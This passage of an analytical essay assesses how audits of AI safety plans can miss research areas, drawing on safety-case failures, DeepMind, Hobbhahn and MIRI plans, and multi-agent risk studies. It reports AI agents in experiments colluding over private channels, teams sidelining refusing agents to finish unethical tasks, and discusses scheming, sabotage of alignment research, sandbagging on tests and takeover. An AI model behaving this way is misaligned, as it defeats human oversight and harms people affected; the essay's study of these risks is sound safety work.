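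The best-known failed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had escaped and touched a hot air duct. All 14 people on board died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate, and he published the Nimrod Review in 2009.

BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The work became a paperwork exercise to document what they already believed. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open, meaning they still needed analysis. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have revealed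 the danger and prevented the accident.

This supports part of the criticism of plan-based audits. Nobody questioned the assumption that the aircraft was safe, and that assumption determined how hard people looked for evidence against it. But the safety case had an entry for fire in the compartment where this one probably began. BAE Systems left the entry open, and officials later accepted the risk as tolerable. The main failure was therefore poor work on a listed item, whereas in the pruned tree the item was missing.

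Haddon-Cave also blamed incompetence and complacency, which makes the Nimrod accident weaker evidence about how people think when they are being careful. Strigini, in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, sets aside errors from causes such as fatigue and dishonesty, and asks which errors remain because of how the human mind works. The experiments with doctors and mechanics are better evidence on that question than the Nimrod accident.

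### Leveson's criticism and the search for defeaters

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. Engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. They would look for different evidence, and might interpret the same test results differently, if they had to show how the system could be unsafe. She prefers hazard analysis, which starts from the harm and works back to its possible causes. She also complained that hardly anyone had evaluated whether safety cases make systems safer.

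Supporters of safety cases mostly accept that the bias exists but reject it as a reason to abandon the method. Tim Kelly of the University of York, who helped develop the standard notation for safety cases, warned in 2008 about "apologetic" cases that avoid uncomfortable truths about a system. Haddon-Cave quoted Kelly's warnings, but he wanted to keep safety cases and make them shorter and more practical. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would think about what could go wrong.

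Other practitioners responded by building the search for objections into the method. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, use the word "defeater" more broadly than AISI does, for any reason to doubt part of an argument. They distinguish three kinds. Suppose a developer claims that an AI agent doesn't sabotage research, and the evidence is that 500 tests found no sabotage:

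- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a case of sabotage outside the tests.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence. For example, the logs of 100 tests might be missing.
- An undercutting defeater leaves the claim and the evidence standing but breaks the link between them. The agent might have behaved well only because it recognised the tests.

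On this approach, confidence in a claim grows as engineers eliminate reasons to doubt it, called defeaters. If they have identified *n* defeaters and eliminated *i*, they write their confidence as *i*|*n*. Eliminating nine of ten defeaters gives 9|10, which drops to 9|11 if someone finds another. This answers Leveson's main point well, because it gives engineers a reason to look for problems and makes unanswered objections visible. But *n* includes only the defeaters that somebody has thought of. A team that thought of only three could eliminate them all and report 3|3, when a more imaginative team would have found twelve and reported 3|12.

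A reviewer can also challenge the list itself by raising the defeater that the engineers have overlooked a hazard. The debate sketch allows for this with its side-claim that the list of harms is complete. But a general doubt that the list is complete resembles the "all other problems" branch, which people gave too little weight even when it was printed on the page with a warning. The challenge is likely to have more effect if the reviewer can name a specific missing hazard.

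### From cars and aircraft to a field of research

None of these studies tested audits of a research field, and auditors have some advantages over the people who were tested. The students and doctors were answering questions in an experiment, and nobody asked them to look for what was missing. An auditor can spend weeks looking, consult people who reject the plan, and publish a draft for others to criticise. Noticing that an area is missing may also be easier than estimating its share of a total. A mechanic who put only 21.5% under "other" might still have named the ignition system if someone had asked what the tree left out.

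Other differences make the auditor's job harder. Mechanics have repaired cars with faulty ignition systems, so they can recall such faults when the branch is missing. Alignment researchers have no such experience with the AI systems that many plans are about, so their expertise may help them less in noticing omissions. The experimenters also gave people a branch for "all other problems", but a checklist copied from a plan usually has no such line.

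The psychologists also knew what they had removed, and could work out that "other" should have been 46.8% because another group had seen the full tree. Nobody has a full tree of alignment research. *How Many Alternatives?* (2009) points out that treating a list of possibilities as complete assumes that one knows all the possible outcomes in advance, and that in many practical situations such lists are incomplete or open to dispute. An auditor may recall multi-agent theory, because it already exists, but even a careful one cannot recall a research programme that nobody has conceived.

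Given the experiments, auditors and their readers will probably give too little weight to research outside the checklist, even if they know the checklist is incomplete. Nothing in the experiments suggests that this problem is worse for plans than for other lists. A taxonomy with no entry for multi-agent systems is also a pruned tree, as is a list of threats that omits harm from several obedient AIs.

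They also don't show that auditors would do better without a list. The fault tree results compare a longer tree with shorter ones, and people who saw the longer tree gave substantial weight to causes that people who saw the shorter ones largely overlooked. A detailed plan may similarly remind an auditor of necessary work that would never have come up in an open discussion, such as the toy plan's check on whether the AIs are trustworthy.

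## Which assumptions do the published plans share?

Combining the steps of several safety plans into one checklist makes an audit less likely to overlook something only if the plans leave out different things. If one plan omits multi-agent theory, for example, another may include it. But the published plans share several assumptions, and some people wrote or reviewed more than one of them, so they may also share omissions.

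### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

Shah and colleagues base Google DeepMind's plan on five assumptions, including the one about sudden jumps in capability.

Shah and colleagues assume that the current paradigm will continue, meaning that AI will keep improving through learning, search, better algorithms, and more computing power and data. In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, Albanie, a co-author who worked mainly on the assumptions, told Filan that this is one of the looser ones. It would still hold if something else replaced transformers, the type of neural network behind today's models. It would fail if the leading systems were copies of human brains, or if they relied on hand-built logic without learning. If progress stalled, much of the plan would become irrelevant, but so would much of the danger. A new paradigm would be worse, because Shah and colleagues would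 have to reconsider their whole approach. Their evidence covers only the years to 2030, and Albanie thinks they will very probably replan before then.

The plans also assume that AI will keep improving after it reaches human level. People will therefore need AI to help them supervise AI, and AIs will eventually have to do most of the intellectual work on safety.

The assumption about timelines excludes the most research. Shah and colleagues are very uncertain about when powerful AI will arrive but find it plausible by 2030. They want "anytime" measures, which a developer could add to its current training methods at short notice. They therefore leave out agent foundations, the science of deep learning, and formal methods (mathematical proofs about software). They consider all three worth funding as longer-term bets but aren't yet confident that the first two will help.

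The last two assumptions are about speed. The first is that AI that does research might accelerate AI progress, which would produce better AI researchers and still faster progress. The second is that there will be no large jumps in capabilities. This is compatible with the first because it concerns how capabilities respond to inputs such as research effort, not how fast they grow from month to month. The plan can tolerate surprises that are rare, moderate in size and limited to narrow abilities.

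Shah and colleagues also defer goal drift, in which a system's goals change as it forms new concepts during use. They judged in April 2025 that models learned too little during use for this to be pressing. They defer the risks from an AI that edits its own network as well. They leave out governance because it needs to involve wider society, although they consider it at least as important as the technical work.

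Their approach to misuse depends on an assumption outside the list of five, that dangerous abilities will appear in large models from a few central developers, which can then restrict access. If someone could assemble a dangerous system from easily copied parts, restricting any one part would achieve little.

The plan is still current. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) call it the best place to read their team's overall vision. DeepMind has since added detail on what to do if alignment fails, in a 35-page roadmap that treats AI agents as possible rogue insiders (Fortune, *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*, 2026). In a 2026 interview, *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, Shah says his team often looks between three months and five years ahead.

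Shah and colleagues find their approach most similar to the one Anthropic described in 2023, though they put more emphasis on monitoring, security and training for unusual situations. OpenAI's 2022 approach focused on automating alignment research, which Shah and colleagues see as a way to speed up the work, not as the main aim. The Anthropic and OpenAI documents are too old to be a good guide to what those companies intend now.

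### Eight conditions that must all hold

Michael Dickens considers DeepMind's plan the best from any leading AI company, though he had not checked for newer ones. He argues in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, which he posted in June 2026, that it would fail if any one of at least eight conditions failed:

- AI capabilities improve at a fairly predictable pace, without large jumps.
- Once stronger capabilities appear, there is enough time to work out safeguards.
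- Google or someone else can tell what level of capability is dangerous.
- Tests can bring out dangerous capabilities if a model has them.
- Google can align the AI that it uses for alignment research, or spot misalignment easily, or manage without aligning it.
- Google will spend enough of its computing power on alignment research, even if other uses are more profitable.
- An AI that is useful enough to solve alignment does not threaten human survival.
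- An AI short of superintelligence can, in principle, solve alignment.

Only the condition about large jumps is among DeepMind's five stated assumptions, although Shah and colleagues discuss several of the others elsewhere in the plan.

Dickens gives no probabilities, but a calculation illustrates his concern. If each of the eight conditions independently has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, so the plan would probably fail.

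However, the conditions are not independent. Predictable progress would give Google more time to develop safeguards and improve its tests. If alignment turns out to be easy, a fairly weak AI could solve it, and a weak AI is also less likely to threaten human survival. The probability that all the conditions hold is therefore the product of each one's probability *given that the earlier ones hold*. If the first has a 90% chance and each later one has a 97% chance given the earlier ones, the result is 0.9 × 0.97⁷, or about 73%. If we know only that each condition has a 90% chance, the result could be anywhere from 20%, if no two conditions ever failed together, to 90%, if they always failed together.

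Dickens also overstates how brittle the plan is. If a test misses a dangerous capability in a model that happens to be aligned, for example, disaster need not follow. He acknowledges that the plan's second line of defence is to contain a model that turns out to be misaligned. But containment helps less with later systems. Shah and colleagues expect aligned AIs to help align their successors, and point out that containment alone does not make this possible. A contained AI might be unable to cause a catastrophe but still do poor alignment research, or sabotage it in ways that are hard to detect.

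### Plans with more than one route

Dickens calls this kind of plan "depth-first", because it follows one path and every step has to work. He thinks the field needs such plans but also wants "breadth-first" ones. In a breadth-first plan, action X might depend on condition A, while action Y needs only condition B and action Z needs only condition C. If each condition independently has a 60% chance of holding, a plan that needs all three will work about 22% of the time, and a plan that needs any one of them will work about 94% of the time.

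Dickens also thinks that the biggest holes are easier to find in a broad plan, and that the earliest branches matter most because they cover the most probability. He wants AI companies to publish what they will do if a step in their main plan fails.

One reader of his post doubted that much breadth is possible. The reader thought that nothing would help if an AI could become vastly superhuman after 16 hours of training with no warning signs, and that otherwise people would have to build a chain of AIs in which each one reliably aligns the next. The reader is right that planning for a scenario is useless if nobody could do anything in it, but these two cases leave out the possibility that governments stop the training.

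Dickens's example of a broad plan, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), does include that possibility. It covers four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects the current path of AI development to end in human extinction by default.

- *Off Switch and Halt*: countries build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development, and then probably use them.
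- *US National Project*: the United States races to build superintelligence before anyone else.
- *Light-Touch*: governments mostly leave the decisions to AI companies.
- *Threat of Sabotage*: countries hold back each other's projects by sabotaging them or threatening to.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) recommends the first and considers the other three too dangerous. An auditor can still use all four, because they call for different technical work. A halt requires ways to check how countries use advanced AI chips. A national project needs an accurate measure of the American lead, which is hard to get if models deliberately do badly on tests. Deterrence by sabotage works only if countries can see how much progress their rivals have made. DeepMind's plan has no obvious place for most of this work. A long halt would also allow time for the slow research that an "anytime" plan leaves out.

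However, the four scenarios differ mostly in what governments do. In all of them, Barnett and Scher expect today's methods to lead soon to AI that nobody knows how to control. Adding their report to DeepMind's plan would do little to help an auditor decide what to study if AI came from a different paradigm.

### The same assumptions and the same people

Hobbhahn's *What’s the short timeline plan?* resembles DeepMind's plan more closely.

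| | Shah and colleagues | Hobbhahn | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of very capable AI | Today's methods | Today's methods | Today's methods |
| When it might arrive | By 2030 | By 2027 | Soon |
| Who will do the later safety research | Mostly AIs | Mostly AIs | People, during a long halt |
| Whether development stops | Outside the plan's scope | No | Yes, if the plan succeeds |

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, Hobbhahn, and MIRI all expect today's methods to produce very capable AI soon. Hobbhahn and the DeepMind team also expect early AIs to do much of the research needed to align later ones, and the AI2040 alignment roadmap makes the same assumption. MIRI doesn't share it, so an auditor who already has DeepMind's plan would probably learn more from MIRI's than from Hobbhahn's.

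Hobbhahn's plan would still fill a gap in the toy plan, which assumed that models' written reasoning would stay readable. He wants developers to rely mainly on monitoring that reasoning if it stays readable and honest, and otherwise mainly on control methods that work without this.

The bylines and acknowledgements show that some of the same people contributed to different plans. Hobbhahn thanks eight people for comments, including Mikita Balesni, Josh Clymer, Jérémy Scheurer and Buck Shlegeris. DeepMind's plan cites a 2024 paper on safety cases for scheming, in which an AI hides its real goals from its developers. Those four commenters wrote it with Hobbhahn, Rohin Shah, David Lindner and others. Shah and Lindner also co-wrote the DeepMind plan, as did Jonah Brown-Cohen, who worked with AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, on the debate rules described earlier. The ten people thanked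 in DeepMind's acknowledgements for commenting on a draft are all listed as DeepMind researchers, and one of them is also an author.

This doesn't prove that they all think alike. People often comment on a draft because they disagree with it. Neither Hobbhahn nor DeepMind thanks Barnett or Scher by name, so some published plans come from outside this group.

Planners already worry about similar overlaps within their own plans. Shah and colleagues recommend that different people design and test safeguards against misuse, "to reduce the risk of shared blind spots". Hobbhahn wants strong evidence that a developer's layers of defence would not all fail for the same reason. An auditor should ask for similar evidence before treating five plans as five separate checks.

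### How much do extra plans help?

If, for illustration, five plans each had an independent 50% chance of omitting a particular useful approach, the chance that all five omitted it would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

Now suppose there is a 40% chance that a shared assumption makes every planner omit it. For each plan's total chance of omission to remain 50%, a planner who isn't misled by the assumption must omit the approach with some probability *q*, where

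0.4 + 0.6*q* = 0.5,

so *q* = 1/6. If these remaining omissions are independent, the chance that all *n* plans omit the approach is

0.4 + 0.6 × (1/6)ⁿ.

| Number of plans | All omit it, if independent | All omit it, with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 42% |
| 5 | 3% | 40% |

When the plans share the assumption, the second plan helps a little and the next three hardly help at all. Even with a hundred plans, there would be a 40% chance that all of them omit the approach. Adding one plan from someone who doesn't share the assumption, with an independent 50% chance of omitting the approach, would cut that chance to 20%. In this example, one outsider's plan helps more than any number of additional plans from the same group.

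Nobody knows the real numbers, and they would differ between approaches. Expecting short timelines could lead many planners to leave out agent foundations, for example, but would give them no reason to leave out monitoring.

### Shlegeris's second thoughts

Shared expectations can also affect how much risk a planner accepts. In early 2023 Buck Shlegeris, of the research group Redwood Research, gave a talk about "the current alignment plan". He imagined a company that could soon build AI powerful enough to transform the world. If it didn't use this AI, a rival's AI might cause a catastrophe, but if it did, its own AI might seize power. He proposed using AIs to help people judge other AIs' work, and testing models in situations where they seemed to have a chance to cause a catastrophe. He considered only the year or two in which AI would go from unimportant to overwhelming, and left earlier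 and later problems to others.

Shlegeris thought most of this was uncontroversial among people at large AI companies who did practical alignment research out of concern about an AI takeover. He expected more disagreement from users of the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research.

He later wrote that his attitude to the risks had been "way too blasé". He thought there was a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover if companies followed this kind of plan and deployed such AI within ten years, and he considered that totally unacceptable. That figure had come to feel low because his own estimate had once been much higher and he spent a lot of time arguing with people who were far more pessimistic.

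A lower risk target matters for an audit because it requires different research. Shlegeris came to think that people might aim for a risk of about 1%, partly by automating research and development over ten years instead of one. He also wanted much stronger arguments that AIs were safe, perhaps from studying their internal workings or from theory that would hold for far more powerful systems. An auditor who used the original plan's steps as a checklist would have had less reason to ask for that work.

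But people close to him helped him see the mistake. He credits conversations with Beth Barnes, who was working on safety standards for AI companies, and Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague he had already thanked for discussions that helped with the talk. Greenblatt also commented on Hobbhahn's plan. People in the same circle can evidently correct one another, at least when one of them works on a different part of the problem.

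### Agreement can also come from good evidence

Planners may share an assumption because it is well supported. Shah and colleagues have good reasons to expect the current paradigm to continue. The computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, companies have invested heavily in present methods, and no rival approach shows similar promise. Planners working independently could reach the same conclusion from this evidence. Albanie found that writing the assumptions down made him ask what evidence supported them and when the team should abandon them.

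Surveys of AI researchers outside the circle are one way to test this defence. Shah and colleagues cite three that asked when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. These dates are well after 2030, but they don't contradict DeepMind's plan, which only requires that powerful AI by 2030 be plausible. The forecasts have also moved towards the planners' view.

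Economists have been more sceptical about acceleration. In a 2018 survey that Shah and colleagues also cite, the median forecast was global growth of about 2% a year until 2100. But the survey predates the recent progress in AI, so it is weak evidence of what economists would say now.

There is little agreement about the size of the danger. In *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Scher saying that some experts put the chance that AI kills everyone at 5%, some at 40% and some at 90%. People can therefore share a plan's technical assumptions and still disagree widely about whether the plan is good enough.

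*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) covers strategy more directly, reporting interviews with 17 people about what human-level AI will look like, what the field should try to achieve and what mistakes it has made. Not every topic came up in every interview, so more interviewees may hold a view than expressed it. An auditor can use the answers to find ideas that a plan lacks, but not to measure how widely people agree with the plan's assumptions.

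The surveys of AI researchers and economists, as Shah and colleagues report them, cover dates and growth but not whether early AIs can be trusted to do alignment research. That question matters more to DeepMind's and Hobbhahn's plans than the exact date does. An auditor could ask it of machine-learning and security researchers who had no part in either plan, and ask those who answer "no" what they would work on instead.

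## What does a plan written for one developer leave out?

Most of the published plans are also written for a single company, either real, like Google DeepMind, or imaginary. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder now called Coefficient Giving, set out what an imaginary company called Magma should do if it expected to build transformative AI within a year. Josh Clymer, who commented on Hobbhahn's plan, also wrote his 2025 plan for a company called Magma.

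Karnofsky discussed only one company for convenience, and expected to give several companies much the same advice. If he is right, an auditor misses nothing by using a plan written for one company. His critics would point to harms that arise between companies, which separate advice to each company may leave out.

### The research that Magma needs

Magma faces the same dilemma as the company in Shlegeris's talk, since both its own AI and a less careful rival's could cause a catastrophe. Karnofsky therefore wants Magma to build AI that is safe and can reduce the danger from others. The table below lists four parts of his plan, a research question that each one raises, and a related question that an auditor would not get from the plan.

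| Part of Magma's plan | Question it raises | Related question it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate rewards in training | How can supervisors avoid rewarding deception they have missed? | What does a model learn from dealing with other companies' models? |
| Adversarial training, a search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour | What would tempt this model to seize power? | Could another company's model threaten or bargain it into doing harm? |
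| Testing | How dangerous is this model? | How dangerous are many models together, if none is dangerous alone? |
| Checks and balances between AIs | Will Magma's models collude against their supervisors? | Will they collude with a rival's models? |

Karnofsky worries about collusion between AIs. For example, one AI might help to deceive people now because it expects a more powerful AI to reward it later. He suggests that Magma give its AIs different abilities and incentives to make such deals harder. But he considers only Magma's own AIs. His plan also has no step for a slow loss of human influence in which every AI system works as intended.

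A follow-up, *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed*, also focuses on Magma. One of its two authors gives Magma a 25% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe caused by AI, and the other gives it 56%. They propose further research on how likely Karnofsky's assumptions are and how Magma's strategy would change if some were different.

### Harm without a failing system

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) describe the use of AI as people delegating tasks to systems. In the simplest case, one person or institution delegates to one AI system. They found that much of the technical research on catastrophic risk was about this case, and they wanted researchers to prepare for cases with several people, several systems, or both.

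They don't expect the simplest case to last. Once a company has a powerful system under control, outsiders will want a share in it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The company can make money by selling copies, and rival research groups will try to build their own. If Magma succeeded, it would therefore soon be in a world with many owners and many systems.

In that world, a dangerous system could appear even though no single group built it. Critch and Krueger imagine that Group A runs a powerful system that people can still stop, because it lacks some key ability. Group B then publishes a new algorithm. Group A's system learns of the algorithm, uses it to gain the missing ability, and becomes unstoppable. Each group could have passed a safety review of its own work.

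*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) is about processes that tend to reach the same result whichever people, companies or AIs carry out the steps. For example, if one person wanders off while a group is walking to a restaurant, the others keep walking and that person catches up.

Critch's main story is the "Production Web". Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, too fast for regulators to follow, while selling people cheap goods. Eventually they use up things people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water. In another version the software replaces engineers before managers, and the ending is the same. Correcting or closing one company would not help much, because its competitors would carry on.

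One commenter asked where in Critch's Production Web story a company with aligned AI would act against its own shareholders' interests. This is a good objection. Critch says the companies' real objectives are opaque results of training for productivity, so better alignment methods would help.

The objection works less well against another of Critch's stories, the "flash war". Two countries, each hoping to deter the other, build AI systems that detect attacks and retaliate with overwhelming force. One system malfunctions, and the false alarm starts a war that kills everyone. Either country could make its own detector more reliable, but they would have to cooperate to replace the mutual threats with a safer arrangement.

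Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their future without a war or a coup. People influence the economy and the state deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, but also because institutions need them. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so companies depend on people as workers and customers.

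If AI did most of the work, this dependence would weaken. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. Companies that kept people in charge would lose to faster competitors, and the winners could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. People would then find it harder to use the law to protect their place in the economy. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions is not enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

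They want research on how to measure the loss of human influence, how to protect that influence, and how people and AIs behave at the scale of a civilisation. An auditor with Magma's plan would have no reason to ask for any of this. However, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment, including theirs, assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while companies and states still needed human workers, people would keep much of their influence. The case also rests mainly on reasoning about incentives, since AI has not yet displaced people on anything like the scale they describe.

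### Teams of AI agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) question whether AGI will arrive as a single system. They work at Google DeepMind, whose safety plan sets structural risks aside. They suggest that AGI might first appear as a patchwork of agents, none of which is generally capable. For example, one agent could organise the work of three others, which would find a company's filings, extract the figures and analyse the trends. The first agent would then combine the results into a financial report that none of the four could have produced alone.

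A plan that relies on testing each new model for dangerous abilities could fail against a patchwork of this kind, because every model might pass without anyone noticing that the network as a whole had become generally capable. Tomašev and colleagues propose monitoring what groups of agents can do and how they connect. They also propose having agents trade inside controlled markets, with safety standards for individual agents, human oversight and regulation as further layers of defence. A plan-based auditor could count everyone working on capability tests and report that testing was well covered, even if they all tested models one at a time.

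Experiments have shown that a team of AI agents can behave worse than its members do alone. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave single agents and teams 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethics. In one, a regional bank wanted to increase its profits, which a real lender had done by making discriminatory loans.

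On average, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. With Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, the ethics gap was 2.92 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Some of the gap arose because single agents refused more often. In a team, the agents willing to do the task stopped emailing any agent that refused and finished the work without it. But the gap was still 2.27 points after Shen and colleagues removed all the refusals.

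Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average, which was impossible. The team had one manager and eight programmers. The share of sepsis cases that its program caught was lower than a single agent's by:

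- 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment;
- 36 points with Opus 4.7;
- 35 points with Opus 4.6;
- about 5 points with Opus 4.1 and 1 point with Sonnet 4.6.

Much of the gap came from what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Agents kept to their own part of the program, so they were less likely to test whether the whole was safe. If they found a problem, they were more likely to ignore it or leave it to someone else. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of meeting them, with the power to change any file.

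These results need some caution. The four people who wrote the second paper had also worked on the first, so the two are not independent. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so the gap doesn't simply grow with capability. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that aligned agents can form misaligned groups, but concedes that no study has shown that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand.

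Each team also consisted of copies of one model. Magma could run all these experiments itself. Its plan omits tests of teams, but Magma could easily add them alongside tests of single models and still have a plan for one developer.

### Models from different companies

Research on what happens when Magma's AI meets a rival's is harder to fit into the plan. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, in which AIs with the same goal fail to work together, from conflict between AIs with different goals. Hammond, Chan and colleagues also discuss collusion, in which AIs cooperate when people want them to compete. They point out that aligning each AI with its owner does not prevent conflict, because the owners may want incompatible things.

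*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 scenarios based on simple games. The models failed to choose the action that was best for the group as a whole in 39% of cases. Many scenarios were prisoner's dilemmas, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated in 98% of these, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cooperated in 2%.

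Cobben and colleagues report results for models paired with copies of themselves, but a rough calculation shows what might happen if Claude were paired with Grok. If each kept to its usual cooperation rate and neither saw the other's choice, both would cooperate only about 2% of the time (0.98 × 0.02). Claude would cooperate and Grok would defect about 96% of the time (0.98 × 0.98).

In one scenario, two rival countries decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. Claude chose to limit them, and Grok chose to speed up. That is the worst result for the country that limits, and Claude's developer could not have predicted it by testing Claude against itself. A developer who trains a model to cooperate therefore also needs to know when cooperation is safe and how two AIs could make an agreement that each trusts the other to keep. Cobben and colleagues found that changing the rules of the game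 could help, and that a mediator helped most.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), models from three companies, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played national leaders against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. No model ever chose to give way or withdraw, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Claude won all three of its games against GPT-5.2 without a deadline and lost all three with one. Three games per condition are too few to establish a pattern, and a model playing a Cold War leader may not behave as it would in a real negotiation. But the reversal suggests that a model's behaviour towards a rival can depend on conditions that a developer might not think to vary.

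The evidence on collusion is mixed. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) tested twelve models by offering them secret help against their competitors. Models that refused help openly described as an unfair advantage accepted the same help when it was described neutrally.

In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents a private channel while they worked on a shared task with others. Most of the 19 models showed some tendency to collude without being asked. In the printed example, which is mild, one agent tells another which job it will take and suggests that they avoid duplicating work. When the researchers told agents to collude, the agents often planned it in their messages but then acted normally. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that many supposedly isolated agents had communicated with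 one another during a test.

Collusion between AIs matters even to a developer with no interest in its rivals. Hammond and colleagues observe that a growing number of proposals for making AI safe involve several AIs. Debate, for instance, would fail if the two debaters cooperated to mislead the judge.

### How much of this research exists?

The 2025 edition of the annual index of technical AI safety research has a category for agendas that put multiple agents first. It lists the following numbers of papers and other outputs from the year to November 2025:

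| Agenda | Outputs |
|---|---|
| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | 12 |
| Tools for aligning multiple AIs | 12 |
| Aligning what? (institutions, economies and other alternatives to a single agent) | 13 |
| Aligned to who? (differing human values and cultures) | 9 |
| Aligning to context | 8 |
| Aligning to the social contract | 8 |

That makes 62 outputs, or about 8% of the roughly 800 links in the index. Only the two agendas at the top are mainly about how several AIs behave together, and their 24 outputs are about 3% of the total. By comparison, the index lists 22 outputs for control and 44 for sparse coding, a single technique in interpretability. Multi-agent research is therefore a small part of the field, but people are working on it.

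The count is probably too low. It ends before the 2026 experiments, and the index leaves out policy and indirect risks, which would exclude some work on gradual disempowerment. The count also covers only work aimed at AI safety. Critch noted in 2021 that many AI researchers already studied how groups of learning agents form alliances or exhaust shared resources, but that hardly any of them also worked on existential risk. An auditor who found little work in this area might do better to recruit those researchers than to train new ones.

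The four documents that argue for this work share contributors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The same was true of the planners. Krueger co-wrote both ARCHES and *Gradual Disempowerment*. Kulveit, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, contributed to the report by Hammond and colleagues, as did two of the five people who wrote *Distributional AGI Safety*.

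### Rivals as a time limit

Defenders of single-developer plans can reply that a plan has to address someone who can act. Magma can change how it trains its models, but nobody can change "the economy" in the same way, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves know of no adequate plan. This is a good reason for a company to write a plan about its own work. But the reader of a coverage audit is often a funder, who can pay for research that no single company would do. Governments can also act on problems between companies. For example, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) discusses failures in agent interaction and ways to control them.

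A second reply is that this research can wait. Critch and Krueger describe an optimistic view that people who had learned to control one AI could agree by ordinary political means on how to use many. The Montreal Protocol offers some support, since countries signed this ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. But a similar delay could be too long under plans like Magma's, which give the leader two years or less before a rival catches up. Critch and Krueger also cite the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, when competing trading programs interacted too fast for anyone to negotiate.

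Defenders can add that the plans do include rivals. The rival is the reason that Magma has to hurry, and the AI2040 roadmap even sketches some outcomes with several powerful actors. The difficulty is that a time limit says very little about the rival. If *L* is the lead time and the steps of the plan take *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on up to *d*ₖ, then Magma needs

*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₖ ≤ *L*.

This raises some questions about the rival, such as how to measure *L* and how to stop the rival from shortening it by stealing Magma's models. But Magma's list of research would be the same for any two rivals with the same *L*, even if one built AI that keeps agreements and the other built AI that exploits anyone who cooperates.

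Karnofsky's plan leaves out less, because he wants Magma to share alignment methods with its competitors and to use its AIs to help enforce agreements and detect violations. But most of these tasks are for AIs that Magma has already made safe, so the plan gives people little reason to study the tasks beforehand.

An auditor can check any plan for this problem by replacing the rival with a deadline. In the toy plan, "six months ahead of its nearest competitor" becomes "finish within six months", and the three steps stay the same. Barnett and Scher's scenario of deterrence by sabotage would make no sense with this change, because it depends on how rivals respond to one another.

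## How do assumptions about lead time and government change the list of gaps?

A planner who treats a rival's progress as a deadline has to estimate how much time is left, which depends largely on governments. A company with a six-month lead has six months if nobody intervenes, but it might have ten years if the United States and China agreed to slow down together. The lead time affects which research a plan includes, so two auditors who agree on every technical question can report different gaps if they disagree about what governments will do.

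In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote separate plans for different levels of political will, meaning how much governments and companies would give up to reduce the risk that misaligned AI takes over.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Lead time | What they do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
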